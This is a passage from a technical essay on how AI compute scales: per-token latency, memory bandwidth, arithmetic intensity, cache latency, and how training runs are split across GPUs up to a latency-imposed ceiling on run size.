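Comparing whole tasks gives a similar result. Jacob Steinhardt (2022), in *How fast can we perform a forward pass*, estimated that a large cluster of A100s could run a network like Chinchilla in about 0.7 milliseconds per pass, compared with about 250 milliseconds for a person to read a word, which makes the machine about 360 times faster. Models in use are slower than this estimate. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that benchmarks AI chips, reports a top speed for V4-Pro on two current Nvidia systems of 285 tokens per second, or 3.5 milliseconds per token. That is about 70 times faster than a person reads a word.

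The speed gap between chips and brains varies enormously with the task. A commenter on the essay on clock speeds estimates that computers multiply large whole numbers at least ten billion times faster than people, but write text only about 20 times faster. The text estimate assumed 50 tokens per second, and the fastest services are now several times faster than that.

One participant in the same discussion argues that special hardware could bring back the factor of a million or more if it had a separate multiplier for every weight in the network. For 175 billion weights, this would take several hundred thousand times as many multipliers as an H100 has. Another participant objects that signals would need time to cross so much silicon, and that later layers would still have to wait for earlier ones. The proposed solution was to divide the circuit among thousands of chips with optical links.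 Much faster passes may still be possible, but they would require a vast amount of extra hardware, and the wiring delays are untested.

Faster units, like more efficient chips, lower only the constant a in the cost formula. The exponent k depends on how the number of serial steps grows with size, not on unit speed.

The constant still matters a great deal when there is a deadline. An animal that has half a second to react, and whose neurons take 5 milliseconds per step, can't use a network 1,000 steps deep, however many neurons it has. If its neurons were twice as fast, the network could be twice as deep in the same time. According to the depth rule, a network with twice as many layers has about 13 times as many parameters.

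### Writing text one token at a time

A language model can process existing text, such as a user's question, all at once because every token is known. It has to generate new text one token at a time, because it needs token 100 before it can start on token 101. A 10,000-token answer from V4-Pro therefore requires 610,000 layer computations in sequence, which takes 100 seconds at 100 tokens per second.

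In each pass, the chip also has to read the active weights from memory. When the model is writing for a single user, reading takes far longer than the arithmetic, which gives a minimum time:

time per token ≥ bytes of active weights / memory bandwidth

*Bandwidth* is the number of bytes that memory can deliver per second. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives the example of a model with 7 billion parameters stored at 2 bytes each. An A100 reads these 14 gigabytes at 2,039 gigabytes per second, which takes about 7 milliseconds and limits the speed to about 145 tokens per second. If arithmetic were the only limit, the speed could be more than 10,000 tokens per second. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), the same formula limits a phone with a bandwidth of 77 gigabytes per second to 19 tokens per second with an 8-billion-parameter model stored at half a byte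 per parameter.

Chips don't always get close to this limit. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured models with 7 to 8 billion parameters generating text for one user at a time. Nvidia's small L4 chip reached 81% of its peak bandwidth, but the much faster H100 reached only 27%. The study attributes the difference to the time the main processor needs to launch each operation on the GPU. Faster memory doesn't shorten these launches, so they take up a larger share of the time on a faster chip, as Amdahl's law predicts.

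*Speculative decoding* shortens the wait between tokens. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, which it can do because the drafted text already exists. The large model accepts or rejects each token at random, with odds that depend on the token's probability under each model. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and chooses a replacement token. The odds are set so that the final text has exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone.

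If the large model accepts each token with 80% probability, a five-token draft yields an average of 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ ≈ 3.4 tokens per pass. Erdil estimates that speculative decoding roughly doubles the speed of Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B at a similar cost per token.

### A current model on current chips

V4-Pro's 49 billion active parameters take up about 37 gigabytes per token. This estimate uses the dimensions listed in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro inference benchmarks*. Each expert has three tables of 7,168 × 3,072 weights, or 66 million weights in total. A token uses six routed experts in each of 61 layers, which makes about 24 billion weights at half a byte each. The other 25 billion active weights mostly take one byte each.

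Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 is a rack that links 72 Blackwell-generation GPUs. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) models a single Blackwell-based chip die with a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second. Each GPU in the rack has two dies, so it can read about 8 terabytes per second. At that rate, reading 37 gigabytes takes 4.6 milliseconds. The whole network takes up more than 800 gigabytes, which is too much for one GPU, so developers have to split it across several anyway.

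Splitting the weights over n GPUs divides the reading time by n, but the GPUs then have to combine their partial results after every multiplication. Erdil's estimates for systems built from H100s are 4 microseconds to launch a multiplication and 6.8 microseconds to start combining the results, plus 1.2 microseconds for each additional GPU that takes part. The number of GPUs in each exchange grows roughly as the square root of n, because it is best to cut the tables of weights along both rows and columns. With four multiplications in each of 61 layers, and assuming that the delays are the same on a GB300, the time per token is:

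| GPUs | Reading weights | Launches and messages | Total | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (if the network fitted) | 4.6 ms | 1.0 ms | 5.6 ms | 179 |
| 4 | 1.2 ms | 2.9 ms | 4.1 ms | 245 |
| 8 | 0.6 ms | 3.2 ms | 3.7 ms | 267 |
| 16 | 0.3 ms | 3.5 ms | 3.8 ms | 263 |
| 72 | 0.1 ms | 4.8 ms | 4.9 ms | 204 |

Splitting helps up to about ten GPUs. Beyond that, the extra message delays outweigh the time saved on reading, and the full rack is slower than four GPUs.

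Measured speeds are in the same range as those in the table. SemiAnalysis, which tests V4-Pro by replaying real coding sessions, measured 53 to 285 tokens per second per user on the GB300 rack and the similar GB200. The match is partly luck. The version tested, from August 2026, includes a speculative decoding module, which makes it faster than the calculation assumes, but the calculation also leaves out the attention work for long texts, which makes the real system slower. It also ignores more efficient ways of spreading experts over GPUs.

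High speed for each user is expensive. When a GPU writes for many users in the same pass, they share much of the reading of weights, so a large group lowers the cost per token but lengthens the pass. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Chip comparison* shows how steep this trade-off is on the GB300:

| Tokens per second for each user | Total tokens per second per chip | Cost per million tokens |
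|---|---|---|
| 103 | 82,770 | $0.008 |
| 168 | 21,937 | $0.029 |
| 234 | 6,029 | $0.11 |

Generating tokens 2.3 times as fast costs about 14 times as much per token. SemiAnalysis reports that raising the GB200's speed from 150 to 200 tokens per second for each user cuts each GPU's total output by 84%.

### How the time per token grows with size

Steinhardt's analysis implies that width does not affect the shortest possible time for a pass. Each GPU takes a block of the weights just large enough to keep it busy, so a wider network needs more GPUs. Networks 8,192 to 16,384 values wide need 512 to 2,048 GPUs. The time then depends only on the number of layers and the speed of the hardware, so it grows as roughly the 0.27 power of the parameter count. Steinhardt allows about 1.5 microseconds of delay per multiplication and does not model how delays grow as more GPUs exchange messages.

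Erdil includes that growth. A larger dense network takes longer to read, so splitting it over more GPUs saves time, but each exchange then involves more GPUs. At the best number of GPUs, the time per token grows as layers^(2/3) × parameters^(1/3). If the number of layers grows as parameters^(1/4), close to the depth rule, the time per token grows as parameters^(1/6 + 1/3) = parameters^(1/2). A network with a hundred times as many parameters then takes ten times as long per token.

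Google's measurements for PaLM, which Erdil cites, fit the square-root rule well. The best times per token were 4 milliseconds with 8 billion parameters, 13 with 62 billion and 32 with 540 billion. Based on the smallest model's time, the rule predicts 11 milliseconds for the middle model and 33 for the largest. Those results are from 2022, but Erdil found that the rule also matched the speeds at which leading services ran the Llama 3 models in 2024.

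| Conditions (dense network) | Exponent k of time per token in parameters |
|---|---|
| One chip reads all the weights | 1 |
| Best split, with message delays that grow with the number of chips | about 0.5 |
| Unlimited chips, with a fixed delay per layer | about 0.27 |

Better links between chips would bring the exponent down towards 0.27. Davies and colleagues model hardware that takes 1.5 microseconds to combine results on any system with more than 16 chips. Using 128 chips instead of 8 raises the speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 86 to 776 tokens per second, and that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 486 to about 2,100. The smaller model gains less because messages between chips already take up about three quarters of its time per token. Davies and colleagues conclude that hardware could reach 2,000 tokens per second for each user fairly easily, but that 10,000 would require smaller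 models, shorter texts or better algorithms. Training updates also have to follow one another, so the same kind of delay eventually limits how much computation fits into a given time.

In all three cases, the time for one token grows no faster than the number of active parameters. The argument for a ceiling starts from the premise that cost grows faster than size, and this premise fails if cost means the elapsed time of a pass and size means the number of parameters. The same result doesn't automatically hold for chip time, because more chips are busy during each pass. In Erdil's simplified model, generating text at the highest possible speed takes about three times the chip time that the arithmetic alone would need, but that chip time still grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

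## Moving data inside a machine

A GPU can do arithmetic much faster than it can read numbers from its main memory. At 8-bit precision, where each number takes one byte, an Nvidia H100 can do about 10¹⁵ *multiply-adds* per second (one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP). If every multiply-add needed two new numbers from main memory, the chip would have to read 2,000 terabytes per second. According to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, its memory delivers 3.35 terabytes per second, about 600 times less.

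The gap exists because arithmetic circuits are tiny and memory is large. An H100 fits enough multipliers to do about half a million multiply-adds per clock cycle. The billions of weights in a large network don't fit on the same piece of silicon, so they are stored in separate memory chips and reach the multipliers through a limited number of wires. The GPU can work at full speed only if it uses each number many times after fetching it, so it keeps copies in smaller, faster memories near the arithmetic circuits.

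### From main memory to the arithmetic circuits

In a matrix multiplication, the GPU first copies numbers from main memory into the *L2 cache*, which the whole chip shares. The chip has more than a hundred groups of cores, and each group copies the part it needs into its own *shared memory*, which is the same hardware as its *L1 cache*. From there the numbers go into *registers*, the storage right next to the arithmetic circuits. The results travel back the same way. Copying and calculating can overlap, so in the model by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, the multiplication takes as long as its slowest stage, plus a short start-up delay.

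*Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) measures these levels on an H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. It measures latency with a chain of reads in which each memory location holds the address of the next, so no read can start before the previous one ends. The bandwidths below for the two caches assume the chip's maximum clock rate.

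| Memory | Capacity | Latency in clock cycles | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 cache and shared memory | 256 KB per core group, 29 MB in total | 29 to 33 | about 25 TB/s |
| L2 cache, near half | 25 MB | 258 | 7.8 TB/s (both halves) |
| L2 cache, far half | 25 MB | 414 | |
| Main memory | 80 GB | 656 | 1.9 TB/s |

A read from main memory takes about 370 nanoseconds, 20 times as long as one from the L1 cache. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) found that latency on a desktop chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation also jumps whenever the data no longer fit in a cache.

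The chip can have many reads under way at once, so long waits don't necessarily slow it down. To use its full measured bandwidth, the H800 needs about 700 kilobytes of data in transit at any moment. This is feasible for a neural network because a program can usually request weights well before it needs them. For large matrix multiplications, bandwidth matters more than latency. Luo and colleagues tested a hardware unit that copies data in the background. Each read through this unit took about 170 cycles longer than an ordinary one, but the multiplications ran at close to 600 trillion FLOP/s, compared with about 450 trillion without it.

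### Does the cost grow with the square of distance?

Part of Dettmers's case is that data movement "scales quadratically with distance". He points to caches, which use the same technology at every level but get slower as they get larger and farther from the core. Whether the scaling is quadratic depends on what carries the data.

The time a signal takes to cross a plain metal wire grows with the square of the wire's length. The signal arrives when the far end of the wire has charged up. A wire twice as long needs twice the charge and has twice the resistance, so charging it takes four times as long. If a 1-millimetre wire takes 0.1 nanoseconds, a 10-millimetre wire takes 10 nanoseconds.

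Chip designers avoid this by dividing long wires into short pieces with *repeaters*, small amplifiers that boost the signal and pass it on. If there is one every millimetre and each adds 0.02 nanoseconds, a signal takes 1.2 nanoseconds to travel 10 millimetres and 2.4 to travel 20. The delay grows linearly with distance, but the repeaters use some extra silicon and energy.

On a flat chip, a memory with four times the capacity takes up four times the area, but its sides are only twice as long, so the farthest cell is only twice as far away. With repeaters, access time therefore grows roughly as the square root of capacity. With plain wires, it would grow in proportion to capacity.

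The H800's caches allow a rough check of the square-root rule. The L2 cache holds about 195 times as much data as one group's L1 cache, so the rule predicts a latency 14 times as long as the L1 cache's. Plain wires would make it 195 times as long. The measured latency is 8 times as long for the near half of the L2 cache and 13 times as long for the far half.

Two caches are weak evidence for an exponent, and much of the delay isn't in the wires. Reaching the far half takes 156 cycles, or about 89 nanoseconds, longer than reaching the near half. Even at a hundredth of the speed of light, a signal would cross a 3-centimetre chip and return in 20 nanoseconds, so switches and other circuits must account for most of the difference. The square-root rule also doesn't apply between the L2 cache and main memory, because main memory uses a different, denser technology. It holds 1,600 times as much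 as the L2 cache but takes only about twice as long to read.

Dettmers is right that larger memories tend to be slower and that moving data farther takes longer. But the delay grows with the square of distance only in wires without repeaters, and the measured latencies grow far more slowly than that.

### How many wires a larger block needs

Delay is only one cost of distance. A block of circuitry also needs enough wires to exchange data with the rest of the machine. Around 1960, E. F. Rent, an engineer at IBM, noticed a regularity in the company's computers that engineers now call *Rent's rule*:

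wires leaving a block = t × gates^p

A gate is a small logic circuit, and t is the average number of connections for a single gate. The exponent p is usually between about 0.5 and 0.8 for logic circuits, and lower for very regular structures such as memories. The rule is an observation about how people design circuits, not a law of physics.

If p is 0.6, a block with 100 times as many gates needs about 16 times as many wires to the outside. If the block is flat, its edge is only 10 times as long, so the wires eventually run out of room at the edge. Designers can use more layers of wiring or connect through the surface of the chip, whose area grows as fast as the number of gates.

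The wires leaving the block grow 16-fold while the gates grow 100-fold, so each gate in the larger block has only about a sixth as many outside connections. A larger block therefore has to do more work with each number that comes in. The wires inside the block also get longer. Wilm Donath, also at IBM, published an estimate in 1979 that their average length grows as gates^(p − 0.5) when p is above 0.5. The total length of wire then grows as gates^(p + 0.5). At p = 0.6 this is gates^1.1, so a block with 100 times the gates needs about 158 times as much wire.

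The wiring a chip needs therefore grows slightly faster than its number of gates. This relationship doesn't carry over to the number of parameters in a network, because a larger network doesn't need a larger chip. It can run on the same circuits for longer, or on more chips of the same size.

### Arithmetic intensity

Whether a chip spends its time calculating or waiting for data depends on *arithmetic intensity*, the number of operations per byte moved. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph divide the H100's peak arithmetic speed by its memory bandwidth and get about 299 multiply-adds per byte. A job with a lower intensity leaves some arithmetic circuits idle.

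Matrix multiplication does more arithmetic per number moved as the matrices grow. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiply-adds but moves only 3n² numbers, because the machine reads two matrices and writes one. At one byte per number, the intensity is n³ / 3n² = n/3 multiply-adds per byte. The H100 therefore needs matrices with sides of about 896 to keep its arithmetic circuits busy.

| Side n | Multiply-adds | Bytes moved | Time for arithmetic | Time for memory |
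|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 27 million | 270,000 | 0.027 µs | 0.081 µs |
| 3,000 | 27 billion | 27 million | 27 µs | 8.1 µs |

For square matrices with a side of 300, moving the data takes three times as long as the arithmetic. At 3,000, it takes less than a third as long. This is the main reason data movement doesn't have to take up most of the time as networks grow.

In practice, the matrices have to be larger than the simple ratio suggests. The H800's peak figures imply a side of about 1,100 at 16-bit precision, but in the tests by Luo and colleagues the speed kept rising until the side reached about 7,000.

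The required intensity has not changed much over three generations of Nvidia chips. In *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture*, Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran (2025) measured about 3,850 trillion 8-bit FLOP/s on the Blackwell-generation B200, or 1,925 trillion multiply-adds per second. The chip's nominal memory bandwidth is about 8 terabytes per second.

| GPU | 8-bit multiply-adds per second | Memory bandwidth | Multiply-adds per byte | Side of a square multiplication |
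|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (40 GB) | 312 trillion | 1.56 TB/s | 201 | 600 |
| H100 | 1,000 trillion | 3.35 TB/s | 299 | 896 |
| B200 | 1,925 trillion | 8 TB/s | 241 | 720 |

From the A100 to the B200, arithmetic became about six times as fast and memory about five times as fast. The B200's true ratio of arithmetic speed to memory speed could be lower or higher than the tests suggest. The same tests measured the H200's arithmetic speed at about 50% above the H100's theoretical peak, although the two chips have the same arithmetic hardware. If the B200 result is too high by the same factor, its ratio is about 160. However, *Understanding NVIDIA Grace-Blackwell Unified Memory Through Placement-Controlled Microbenchmarks* (2026) measured only 3,963 gigabytes per second on a GB200, using a simple program that streams long lists through the chip. At that bandwidth, the ratio would be about 490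 and the side about 1,460. Both ratios are within a factor of two of the H100's.

### How much fast memory this takes

The n/3 formula assumes that the chip reads each number from main memory only once, which is possible only if the caches are large enough. When the matrices are too large for the caches, the program cuts them into square tiles and works through a few at a time.

Suppose the fast memory can hold three tiles of 1,000 × 1,000 numbers, one from each input matrix and one for the result. To compute each tile of the result, the chip must load a whole row of tiles from the first matrix and a whole column of tiles from the second.

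| Side n | Multiply-adds | Numbers in the three matrices | Numbers moved | Multiply-adds per number moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10¹² | 300 million | 2.1 billion | 476 |
| 100,000 | 10¹⁵ | 30 billion | 2.01 trillion | 498 |

The larger multiplication has almost the same intensity as the smaller one. Once the matrices are too large to fit in the fast memory, the intensity depends on the size of the tiles rather than the size of the matrices.

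In 1981, the computer scientists Jia-Wei Hong and H. T. Kung proved that if the fast memory holds S numbers, the standard method of multiplying large n × n matrices has to move at least some constant times n³/√S numbers, whatever the order of the steps. With S fixed, data movement grows at the same rate as arithmetic.

Current chips have more fast memory than they need. The H100's 50-megabyte L2 cache could hold three tiles of 4,000 × 4,000 one-byte numbers, which allows about 2,000 multiply-adds per byte, nearly seven times what the chip needs. But this ratio grows only with the square root of the amount of fast memory, so increasing it tenfold requires a hundred times as much.

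This square law gives some support to another of Dettmers's points, that a chip capable of 10 exaFLOP/s (10¹⁹ FLOP/s) would be useless because memory couldn't supply data fast enough. With 8 terabytes per second of bandwidth, such a chip would have to do 625,000 multiply-adds per byte moved to run at full speed. The tile method would need about 4.7 terabytes of fast on-chip memory to achieve that, more than 90,000 times the H100's L2 cache. Developers avoid this problem by using many chips, each with its own main memory, though the chips then have to exchange data.

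### When larger layers don't help

A layer with d inputs and d outputs multiplies its table of d² weights by the tokens' values. For a group of B tokens, the chip does d²B multiply-adds, reads the d² weights once, reads dB input values and writes dB output values. At one byte per number:

intensity = 1 / (1/B + 2/d)

| Tokens processed together | Intensity at width 1,000 | Intensity at width 10,000 |
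|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 | 30 | 32 |
| 512 | 253 | 464 |
| 4,096 | 446 | 2,250 |

The intensity can't exceed the number of tokens, however wide the layer is. When a model writes text for one user, one token at a time, an H100 can use only about 1/299 of its peak arithmetic speed. Speculative decoding helps a little because the model checks several tokens at once. Serving about 300 users together would bring the intensity for the weights close to the balance point, but the chip would still have to read each user's attention keys and values separately.

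Sparse networks need even larger groups. Mistral's Small 4 sends each token to 4 of 128 experts, so each expert receives one token in 32 on average. Giving each expert 300 tokens therefore takes a group of 9,600 tokens. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph note that sparsity lowers the intensity in training for the same reason.

Splitting one multiplication over many GPUs has a similar effect, because it shrinks at least one of the three dimensions on each GPU. For a given amount of arithmetic, intensity is highest when all three dimensions are equal. A multiplication with all three at 896 has an intensity of 299, while one with dimensions of 8,960, 8,960 and 9 takes about the same number of multiply-adds but has an intensity of 9. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph suggest wider layers and larger batches as remedies, but neither is certain to work indefinitely. Very large batches save few training steps,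 and it isn't clear how much depth developers can trade for width.

B200 tests by Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran show the benefit of larger groups. They ran Mixtral-8x7B, an older mixture-of-experts model from Mistral, on texts of 2,048 tokens. One text took 12.3 milliseconds and 32 together took 89.3 milliseconds, so 32 times the work took only 7.3 times as long. Fixed delays in starting each operation probably explain part of this, so the result doesn't measure data movement alone. The test also covers only reading existing text, which is faster than writing new text.

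Low intensity means more data movement per operation, but it doesn't make data movement grow faster than the number of parameters. A dense network with ten times the parameters has ten times as many weights to read for each token it writes. In large batches, the weights are read less often per token, and the tile method keeps the remaining traffic at or below a fixed share of the arithmetic. With the same number of tokens per batch, data movement therefore grows about as fast as the number of parameters, and k is about 1.

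### Memory closer to the arithmetic

Stacked memory consists of layers of memory chips, connected vertically and mounted right next to the processor. This allows many more wires to the processor than ordinary memory elsewhere in the machine has. A B200 has eight such stacks, with a total of 192 gigabytes.

In the GB200 measurements, the same streaming program reached 3,963 gigabytes per second from the nearby stacked memory but only 304 from the main processor's memory, about 7.7% as much. The slower rate was 12% below that of the previous generation's equivalent system, and *Understanding NVIDIA Grace-Blackwell Unified Memory Through Placement-Controlled Microbenchmarks* does not isolate the cause of the drop.

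A network that outgrows the stacked memory can therefore slow down abruptly. Reading the roughly 37 gigabytes that DeepSeek's V4-Pro needs for one token would take about 9 milliseconds at the faster measured rate and about 120 milliseconds at the slower one. The slowdown is a sudden jump in reading time rather than a higher scaling exponent, and developers can avoid it by spreading the network over more GPUs.

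Using fewer bits per number also reduces the traffic. In the tests by Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, Mixtral-8x7B processed 31,033 tokens per second with 16-bit numbers and 76,900 with 4-bit weights, a 2.5-fold increase. Part of this speedup comes from faster arithmetic at low precision. The model's *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose by about 9%.

Each core group in a Blackwell chip also has a new 256-kilobyte memory just for matrix multiplication. It can hold the result of one multiplication for use in the next. A separate unit decompresses data, so programs can store it in compressed form. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran measured a maximum output of 539 gigabytes per second from this unit. That is useful for loading data, but it is less than a tenth of the nominal memory bandwidth, so the unit can't speed up the reading of weights for each token.

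Wafer-sized chips go further and keep the weights on the processor itself. Manufacturers normally cut a silicon wafer into dozens of chips, but the American company Cerebras uses nearly the whole wafer as one. According to the company's own specifications, its WSE-3, from 2024, has 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory with a bandwidth of 21,000 terabytes per second and a peak speed of 125,000 trillion FLOP/s. That works out to about 3 multiply-adds per byte, so the chip can generate text for a few users without leaving most of its arithmetic units idle. The drawback is its limited memory capacity, since V4-Pro takes up more than 800 gigabytes and would fill at least 19 wafers.

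Computing in memory removes the need to read the weights. In the analog version, each memory cell stores a weight as an electrical conductance. The chip applies the inputs as voltages, and the current through each cell is the voltage times the conductance. The currents add up on a shared wire, which gives the weighted sum. For a layer with 7,168 inputs and 7,168 outputs, about 14,000 values move for each token instead of 51 million weights.

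However, electrical noise limits the precision of these sums, and converting between analog and digital signals takes up space and energy. Every parameter also needs its own cell, including those in experts that a token doesn't use, so the amount of hardware grows in proportion to total parameters.

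## Spreading one training run over many machines

An H100 working at its peak 8-bit speed would take about 1,600 years to do the 10²⁶ FLOP of a frontier training run, so developers divide each run over thousands of GPUs. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* compares the original transformer, which trained on 8 GPUs for 12 hours, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, which took about 16,000 GPUs and two months. Dividing a run doesn't change the total arithmetic, but the GPUs have to send each other results and wait for them, so GPU-hours can grow faster than the number of operations.

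### Four ways to divide the work

*Data parallelism* gives each GPU, or each group of GPUs, a full copy of the network and a different part of the training text. Each copy computes a *gradient*, a list of how its own tokens would change every weight. Before updating their weights, the copies add up their gradients so that they all make the same change. In this operation, called an *all-reduce*, every machine contributes a partial sum and receives the total. Each copy receives about two numbers per parameter in every training step, however many copies there are.

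*Tensor parallelism* splits a layer's weight matrices across GPUs, which developers also do to speed up text generation. The GPUs must combine their partial results after every one or two matrix multiplications.

*Pipeline parallelism* divides the network between layers. One GPU might hold layers 1 to 10 and the next layers 11 to 20. The GPUs send little data, because a token's values cross each boundary only once on the way forward and once on the way back. But if the whole batch moved through eight stages together, seven would be idle at any moment, so developers cut the batch into smaller pieces that follow one another through the stages. With p stages and m pieces, the idle share is (p − 1)/(p − 1 + m). With eight stages, 32 pieces reduce it from 88% to 18%. A newer schedule removes nearly all the idle time by postponing some of the backward pass to fill the gaps, but it needs at least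 2p − 1 pieces. Smaller pieces also lower the arithmetic intensity on each GPU.

*Expert parallelism* puts the experts of a mixture-of-experts network on different GPUs. A token's values travel to the GPU that holds the chosen expert, which usually means a new message at every layer.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give a formula for how many numbers each method sends in one training step. The example below is a network with L = 100 layers, a width of d = 10,000 and a feed-forward width of 40,000, trained on batches of B = 4 million tokens. It has N = 80 billion parameters, because their simplified network has only feed-forward layers. Each row shows one method used alone to divide the work into n = 8 parts.

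| Method | What the GPUs exchange | Numbers sent per step | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Gradients, once per step | 2N(n − 1) | 1.1 trillion |
| Tensor | Partial results, in every layer | 4BLd(n − 1) | 112 trillion |
| Pipeline | Token values, at each boundary | 2Bd(n − 1) | 0.56 trillion |
| Expert (8 experts per layer) | Token values, between layers | 2Bd(L − 1)(n − 1)/n | 6.9 trillion |

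Tensor parallelism creates about 100 times as much traffic as data parallelism in this example, so developers keep it within small groups of GPUs with very fast links. The tensor formula applies when n is small. When n is large, it is better to cut the tables along both rows and columns, because the traffic then grows only as the square root of n.

Combining methods reduces the traffic, because the traffic from each method depends on the number of parts it uses, while the number of GPUs is the product of these numbers. Falcon-180B, a 2023 model, was trained on 4,096 GPUs, with the work split into 64 parts by data, 8 within layers and 8 between layers (64 × 8 × 8). For the example network, that combination would send about 123 trillion numbers per step. Splitting only by data, with 4,096 copies of the network, would send 655 trillion, and each GPU would need enough memory for the whole network.

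### Why the steps can't all happen at once

Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so the steps have to happen in sequence. A developer can reduce the number of steps by putting more tokens in each batch, which also lets more GPUs work in parallel. The gradient from one batch is an estimate of the best direction for changing the weights, and more tokens make that estimate more accurate. Once it is accurate enough, adding more tokens barely reduces the number of steps.

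Sam McCandlish and colleagues proposed a formula for this in 2018, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use:

progress per step = maximum progress / (1 + noise scale / batch size)

The noise scale measures how much gradients differ from one example to the next. If it is 4 million tokens and stays constant, the formula implies the following trade-off:

| Batch size (tokens) | Progress per step, relative to the maximum | Steps needed, relative to the minimum | Tokens needed, relative to the minimum |
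|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20% | 5 | 1.25 |
| 4 million | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 16 million | 80% | 1.25 | 5 |
| 64 million | 94% | 1.06 | 17 |

Going from 16 million to 64 million tokens per batch more than triples the compute and saves only 15% of the steps. The *critical batch size* is the point beyond which larger batches save too few steps to justify the extra compute, and researchers define that point differently. In the formula, it equals the noise scale. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (Zhang, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) defines it more strictly, as the largest batch that needs no more than 20% extra tokens. Under either definition, a run needs a minimum number of steps, which adding hardware cannot reduce.

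### Smaller shares for each GPU

Suppose a developer wants to train a network with ten times as many parameters in the same three months. By the Chinchilla rule, the run takes 100 times the compute, so it needs 100 times as many GPUs of the same kind. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the critical batch size grows as the cube root of the number of parameters, so the batch becomes about 2.2 times larger. Each training step then takes 10 × 2.2 = 22 times as much arithmetic. Split among 100 times as many GPUs, that leaves each GPU with only about a fifth as much work per step as in the smaller run.

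As with memory inside a GPU, dividing work into smaller shares means moving more data per operation. If eight GPUs evenly split a matrix multiplication with three equal dimensions, each gets half of every dimension. That is an eighth of the arithmetic but a quarter of the data, so the data per operation doubles. Once the links between GPUs are the bottleneck, utilization halves when the number of GPUs grows eightfold, so it falls as GPUs^(−1/3). Dividing the work between layers as well slows the decline to about GPUs^(−1/4).

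Throughput is the number of GPUs times their utilization, so it grows as the 2/3 or 3/4 power of the number of GPUs. For a given network and batch size, the number of GPUs needed therefore grows as the 1.5 or 1.33 power of the throughput. Doubling the throughput takes 2.8 or 2.5 times as many GPUs, so the run finishes in half the time but uses 41% or 26% more GPU-hours.

To estimate where efficient scaling ends, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph wrote a program that tries every way of dividing a three-month run over a given number of GPUs and picks the fastest. It accounts for memory and network speeds, delays, idle time in the pipeline, and how batch size and depth grow with the network. They set the limit where utilization falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. For dense networks on H100s, the limit is about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or around 15 trillion parameters. It is slightly higher on the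 older A100, at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because the H100's arithmetic speed improved more than its links and memory did. For sparse networks on H100s, it is 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

### The latency ceiling

Beyond that point a developer can still train faster by paying for more GPUs, until latency sets the limit. Some multiplications in a training step must run one after another, so the step can't take less time than they take in total. In the simplified network, each layer has two multiplications in sequence on the forward pass and two on the backward pass. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow 9 microseconds for each, about half to start the multiplication and half to exchange the results. The largest possible run then follows from this figure and three other assumptions: three months of training, 4 million tokens per batch and 100 layers.

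1. One step takes at least 4 × 100 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds.
2. Three months is about 7.8 million seconds, which leaves room for 2.2 billion steps.
3. At 4 million tokens per step, the network can train on 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
4. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for 430 trillion parameters.
5. The training compute is 120 × (4.3 × 10¹⁴)², or about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

At this ceiling, doubling the number of GPUs halves their utilization and leaves the speed unchanged. Keeping the GPUs busy requires a pipeline schedule that takes about three times as long per step, so the largest run that latency allows at good utilization is one ninth as large, at roughly 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

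In general, the largest network has this many parameters:

N = batch size × training time / (80 × layers × latency)

Because compute grows as N², doubling the batch, doubling the training time or halving the number of layers raises the ceiling fourfold, and cutting latency to a tenth raises it a hundredfold. The ceiling therefore depends on how long the run can last. With the same machines, it would be 16 times higher for a year-long run than for a three-month one. According to Epoch AI, runs rarely last longer than six months because hardware and software improve so fast that the model could be out of date by the time it is finished.

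A developer could also get past the ceiling by training on fewer than 20 tokens per parameter, but the same compute would then produce a worse model. The ceiling may be lower for ordinary transformers. The standard design has four multiplications in sequence per layer on the forward pass, not the two assumed here, which would put the ceiling at about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

### How fast batches can grow

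The result depends mostly on how the batch size grows compared with the number of layers. The simple calculation keeps both constant, because Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect them to grow at similar rates and only their ratio matters. They argue on theoretical grounds that the critical batch size should rise as the avoidable loss falls, because a better network makes smaller errors, which take more examples to detect. Combined with the Chinchilla results, this implies that the batch size grows as compute^(1/6), or equivalently as the cube root of the number of parameters.

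Zhang and colleagues measured the growth directly. They trained networks with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters at many batch sizes and counted the steps each needed to reach a target loss. When they increased parameters and training text together, the critical batch size grew as N^0.47. When they kept the text at about 3 billion tokens and only enlarged the network, it barely changed, growing as N^0.087. A network of fixed size, on the other hand, could use larger batches when it trained for longer. The critical batch size therefore depends mainly on the amount of text. Their result in tokens, as Epoch AI gives it, is:

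critical batch size = 17.75 × tokens^0.47

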